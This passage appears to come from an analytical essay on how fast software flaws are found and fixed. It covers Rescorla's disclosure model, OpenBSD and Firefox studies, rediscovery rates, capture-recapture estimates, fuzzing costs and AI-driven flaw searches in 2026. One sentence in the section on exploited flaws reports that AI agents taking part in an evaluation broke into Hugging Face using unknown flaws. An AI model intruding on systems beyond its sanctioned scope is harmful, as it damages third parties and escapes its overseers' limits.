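The assumption about random order is the weak point. In a mailing-list discussion with the same title as the paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a critic said that in their experience different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied that nobody had studied the question enough.

The inequality is still useful, although the quantities in it have changed since 2004. Automatic updates reduce the damage after publication, while models that turn patches into exploits increase it. If developers catch a flaw before release, as Google does with its daily checks of new Chrome code, there is no damage after publication and the repair is always worthwhile. Rescorla advised putting less effort into finding flaws and more into getting patches installed, but made an exception for research into automatic discovery.

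### The supply in OpenBSD's older code

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter answered Rescorla in *Milk or Wine* with more careful data from a single operating system, OpenBSD. They traced each of 140 flaws reported between 1998 and 2005 back to the version that introduced it. Of these, 87 were already in the oldest version they studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

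Ozment and Schechter fitted a statistical model to the dates and estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end. That would put the original number at about 130, with about 40 still to find. The decline was slow, since finding half of the known old flaws took at least 2.6 years. Nobody had recorded how hard people were looking, so some of the decline may reflect a loss of interest in old code. OpenBSD's developers also put unusual effort into security, so this was a favourable case.

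An estimate like this covers only flaws that people can find with the methods of the time. In 2026, Mythos Preview's search of OpenBSD still produced several dozen findings, including the 1998 mistake, which had been in the code for most of the study period. Some of the findings are probably in newer code, but there were clearly still flaws that a new method could find.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. They concluded that both programs became less vulnerable with time.

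The dispute also has a theoretical version. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers whether vulnerabilities could be dense in the mathematical sense. Fractions are dense because there is always another fraction between any two. If vulnerabilities were dense, no search could find them all. But attackers don't find every flaw either, so defenders mainly need to know how much their finds overlap with those of attackers.

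### How often two people find the same flaw

Two studies tried to measure rediscovery and got very different answers. For the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) had rare access to a private group's collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used reports sent to the developers of Chrome, Android, Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL.

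| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | About 200 with exploits, held in secret | 2,679, nearly all high or critical |
| What counts as rediscovery | Somebody else makes the flaw public | A second party reports it before the fix is public |
| Within 90 days | 0.87% | 9.5% for Chrome, 20.2% for Android |
| Within a year | 5.76% | 10.8% for Chrome, 21.9% for Android |

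Much of the difference comes from the kinds of flaws studied. A group that builds exploits for governments looks for flaws that will stay useful, often with methods others don't use. The exploits in the RAND collection lasted an average of 6.9 years. Bounties draw many people to look for flaws in Chrome, and they often run similar fuzzers on the same code. Herr and colleagues also counted a flaw as rediscovered if both Google's own fuzzing system and an outsider had found it.

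Each study misses some rediscoveries. People stop reporting a flaw once a fix is out, so Herr and colleagues could observe each flaw only for a short time. Incomplete records also omitted some rediscoveries. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one. Ablon and Bogart could see only what became public, so they couldn't count cases where a second group secretly had the same exploit.

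For Glasswing and similar programmes, the RAND figure is the closer historical comparison when the attacker is a well-equipped spy agency. It measures the share of a real stockpile of vulnerabilities that other people's searches uncovered, which was about 6% in a typical year and 40% over 14 years. The higher rates are a better guide to criminals who search the way ordinary bug hunters do.

The Chrome data also give a reason to doubt Rescorla's assumption that flaws are found in random order. About 20% of the rediscovered flaws in Chrome had more than one duplicate report. If every flaw had been equally easy to find, that share would have been about 6%. Some flaws may have drawn more reports because they stayed open longer, but a minority are probably much easier to find than the rest.

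Both studies predate the models now used to search for flaws. Akrites estimated that 30% of its reports were duplicates, which suggests that rediscovery has become more common, at least among companies with similar tools.

### What attackers keep

In a simple model, defenders find a share p of the flaws that attackers would find, and a share f of those are fixed in time. Attackers are then left with a share 1 − pf of the flaws they would have found.

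By November 2026, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. If defenders find 80% of the flaws that attackers have (p = 0.8) and maintainers patch 12% of those (f = 0.12), attackers keep about 90% of their flaws. If maintainers patched 90% instead (f = 0.9), attackers would keep 28%.

At the lower rate of repair, better searching helps very little, because even if defenders found every flaw that attackers would find, attackers would keep 88% of them. Fast repair also helps little when defenders find few of the attackers' flaws. If defenders find only 6% of a spy agency's stockpile, as in a typical year of the RAND data, the agency keeps 94% of it even when developers fix those flaws immediately.

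The 12% is probably too low for the most dangerous flaws, because maintainers repair those sooner. But a fix only protects the machines that install it. If half of the vulnerable machines have the fixes, an attacker who picks a machine at random can still use an average of 64% of the flaws in the better case, instead of 28%.

Attackers often need only one flaw, so the number they would have found also matters. The next table assumes that p = 0.8 and that each flaw is equally likely to be repaired, independently of the others.

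| Flaws the attacker would have found | Chance that at least one is left, f = 0.12 | Chance that at least one is left, f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 28% |
| 3 | More than 99% | 63% |
| 10 | More than 99% | 96% |

By this calculation, repairs mostly stop attackers who would have found only one or two flaws. If models help attackers find ten, p and f would both have to be about 98% to bring the chance back down to 28%. Defences that force an attacker to combine flaws help a lot. If an attack needs one flaw of each of two kinds, and the attacker would have found three of each, the chance in the better case falls from 63% to 39%.

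### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

Researchers can also estimate the total number of flaws from the overlap between two searches. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose one search finds 100 flaws in a program, a second finds 80, and 20 are on both lists. The second search found 20 of the first one's 100 flaws, so it seems to find about 20% of the program's flaws. If its 80 flaws are 20% of the total, the program has 400. The two searches have found 160 different flaws, which leaves 240 that neither found.

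The formula works only if every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose the program has 1,000 flaws, 100 easy and 900 hard. The first search finds 50 easy ones and 50 hard ones, and the second finds 40 of each. About 20 of the easy flaws will be on both lists, but only about two of the hard ones. The formula then gives a total of about 360, little more than a third of the true number. The easy flaws increase the overlap between the lists, which makes it look as if fewer flaws remain than actually do.

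Searches can also have too little overlap. If two teams divide the files between them, they will find few of the same flaws and the estimate will be too high. A fuzzer and a model that reads code may have the same problem, because they are good at finding different kinds of flaws.

In the same example, the first search found only 10% of all the flaws but about 28% of those on the second list. If the second searcher is an attacker, p is 0.28 rather than 0.1, because the attacker also finds the easy flaws first. Defenders can therefore remove a useful share of the flaws attackers would find, even while most of the flaws in a program remain undiscovered.

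Real data from Google's test of three models on V8 allow a rough estimate of the total number of issues. Google's security model found 55 issues, and at least one of the other two models also found 45 of these. Together, those two models found between 47 and 83 different issues, depending on how much their results overlapped. The formula gives a total of between 57 and 101. This is almost certainly too low for V8 as a whole, since two of the models are closely related and probably miss the same issues. The estimate is a better guide to what an attacker with a similar model would find in the same number of runs.

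### The rising cost of each new flaw

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how much more computing power it takes to keep finding new flaws, using data from more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same flaws in half the time. But finding one more flaw in the original time may require doubling the machines, and each further flaw may require doubling them again. At that rate, finding ten extra flaws would take 1,024 times as many machines.

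Böhme and Falk simulated all those machines by shortening the times in recorded fuzzer runs, as if every machine shared its discoveries instantly. Real fuzzing would therefore take more computing power than they estimated.

They illustrate the result with a company whose fuzzer, running on 25,000 machines, has stopped finding flaws. The company then runs it on 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. An attacker who then runs the same fuzzer on 5 million machines for a month has at most about a 15% chance of finding another. Even with 250 million machines, the attacker would find no more than five.

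This is encouraging for the defenders' plan, because whoever searches first on a large scale leaves little for the next searcher with the same tools to find. The company in the example also fixes all five flaws before the attacker starts. If it had fixed only one, the attacker could easily find the other four, since finding known flaws again is the part of the search that gets easier with more machines.

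A fuzzer has to do more work to find each new flaw because random searching hits the easy flaws first and then keeps hitting them, while the remaining flaws are each less likely to turn up. Repeated runs of one language model are also partly random, so they probably also find fewer new flaws as they go on. A harness that records what earlier runs tried, like the one Provos built, can avoid some of the repetition.

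A new model can change which flaws are easy to find. Mythos Preview found the old FFmpeg flaw that automated tools had missed, and more fuzzing might never have found it. The rising effort needed to find more flaws may therefore apply to each model separately, and a search with last year's model gives less protection against an attacker using this year's model.

Anthropic's totals don't show whether flaws get harder to find as more are found, because they don't account for new models, additional projects or the number of runs. Its candidates rose by about 3,100 between late May and early September and by almost 12,000 in the next two months, according to VulnCheck, but this faster growth doesn't necessarily mean that flaws became easier to find. A proper test would run one model 10, 20, 40 and 80 times on the same unchanged program and count the different confirmed flaws after each stage.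 If each doubling added about the same number, the fuzzing result would hold for that model.

### What the duplicates in Anthropic's ledger mean

The number of duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger rose from two in September to about 1,650 in November. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck had warned that other people would find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, and he saw the rise as confirmation. If he is right, the rise would be strong evidence that outsiders now find the same flaws as Anthropic's models.

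But in the ledger, Anthropic (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. If a finding matches a known issue, Anthropic can mark it "withdrawn" instead. The 419 withdrawn entries also include findings that Anthropic retracted and some that it re-entered after an edit, so the number of outside rediscoveries among them is unknown.

The duplicates are still useful evidence about searches with similar models. They make up more than a fifth of the 7,349 entries, so Anthropic's searches often found the same flaw again. An attacker with the same model would probably find many of these flaws too. The exact share is less informative, because Anthropic gives each copy of the model a different file to avoid repeats.

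The best figure for rediscovery by outsiders comes from Garrity, who in September counted 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. But some of the 18 may not be true rediscoveries, because developers sometimes remove a flaw by accident when they rewrite the code around it. Ablon and Bogart found that some exploits in their collection had stopped working for this reason.

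### Exploited flaws in 2026

Garrity also checked whether attackers had used any of the flaws that Anthropic found. Of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knew of attacks using two, or 0.45%. Garrity concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger.

The low figure fits that conclusion, but it also fits a successful programme, since a dangerous flaw goes unexploited if defenders find it and users install the fix before attackers know about it. Many of the 442 were also only months old, so attackers had had little time to use them. It would help to know whether the attacks on the two began before the flaws became public. If they did, attackers had found the flaws themselves. If not, they may have relied on the published fix.

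The exploited share is higher among all catalogued flaws, at about 1.4% according to VulnCheck figures cited in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, a November report by the French site Clubic. That share held steady while the yearly number of entries doubled. At that rate, about six of Anthropic's 442 flaws would have been exploited, rather than two, but a result that low would occur by chance about one time in 20.

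Because the share of flaws that are exploited has held steady, the number exploited has grown with the total. In 2025 there were about 48,000 entries, and 1.4% of that is about 670 exploited flaws. By mid-November 2026 there were about 100,000 entries, which puts the number exploited at about 1,400. If the additional entries had been mostly bugs that no attacker wanted, the share should have fallen by about half.

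The increase has at least two possible explanations. Attackers may be finding more flaws themselves, in which case defenders were right to hurry. Or they may be using the growing supply of published fixes, which is the harm Rescorla feared. Google's threat analysts lean towards the second explanation, since they attribute the rise in their own, much smaller count more to rapid attacks than to new zero-days.

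The number of flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists, known as zero-days, is a better measure of whether defenders' searches are working than the number of all exploited flaws. Zero-day attacks could still rise while the searches were helping if attackers' abilities were growing faster. Researchers could compare programs that defenders have searched heavily with similar programs they haven't. If zero-day attacks rose less on the heavily searched programs, the searches would probably be part of the reason.

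It is harder to establish how often attackers find zero-days with AI, because an attack rarely shows how the attacker found the flaw. In one confirmed case, AI agents used previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face. The agents belonged to OpenAI and were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, so the case is good evidence of what AI can do but not of how often criminals use it this way. The early attempt to exploit the PHP flaws is less clear, because whoever made it may have heard a rumour about them.

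### New code

In the 1 − pf model, the supply of flaws is fixed, but developers keep adding new ones. In the OpenBSD study, 53 of the 140 flaws came from code that developers added or changed after the study began. If developers add 40 exploitable flaws a year and defenders remove 50, the supply shrinks by only 10 a year. Firefox later had many more fixes each month than in 2025, but its record doesn't show how much of that work was keeping up with new code.

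Ozment and Schechter found no significant link between the amount of new code and the number of new flaws. One OpenBSD version had 33 reported flaws per million new or changed lines, about four times the rate in the original code. That version introduced OpenSSL and another security component, which may have contained more mistakes and also led more people to search for them. Shi and colleagues, with data up to 2020, add that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones.

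This favours checking each change before release. Such checks remove flaws while they are still easy to fix, and since users never had the flaw, there is no public patch for attackers to study. They don't remove older flaws, so a project also needs to search its existing code.

### Software that few defenders search

Most of the programmes since 2024 have focused on browsers, operating systems and popular open-source projects. A week after Glasswing's launch, Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* warned about software unlike what models were trained on, such as industrial control systems, medical devices and the custom programs of regional banks. A model is likely to be worse at finding flaws in these without help. But an attacker who knows the field could supply the knowledge the model lacks and search systems that Anthropic's engineers don't understand well enough to check.

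The essay doesn't test this, but Microsoft's experience fits it. The company's engineers wrote a plug-in so that MDASH, their search system, could test one part of Windows. An attacker with the same knowledge could write a similar tool.

Upstream repairs help with the open-source parts of these products, but not with the manufacturer's own code. Suppose defenders find 80% of the flaws attackers would find in a browser, and developers fix 90% of those in time. For a hospital device, suppose defenders find only 10% and developers fix 30% of those in time. Attackers would still be able to use 28% of the flaws they find in the browser and 97% of those they find in the device.

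Attackers who can choose their targets may then move from the browser to the device. For the device, p and f are both low, so raising only one would achieve little. If defenders found 80% of the flaws but the manufacturer fixed only 30% of those in time, attackers would still have 76%. Schneier on Security recommends giving models to more specialists, such as control-systems engineers and people who work on medical-device security. These specialists could raise p, but manufacturers would still have to write the fixes and hospitals would have to install them.
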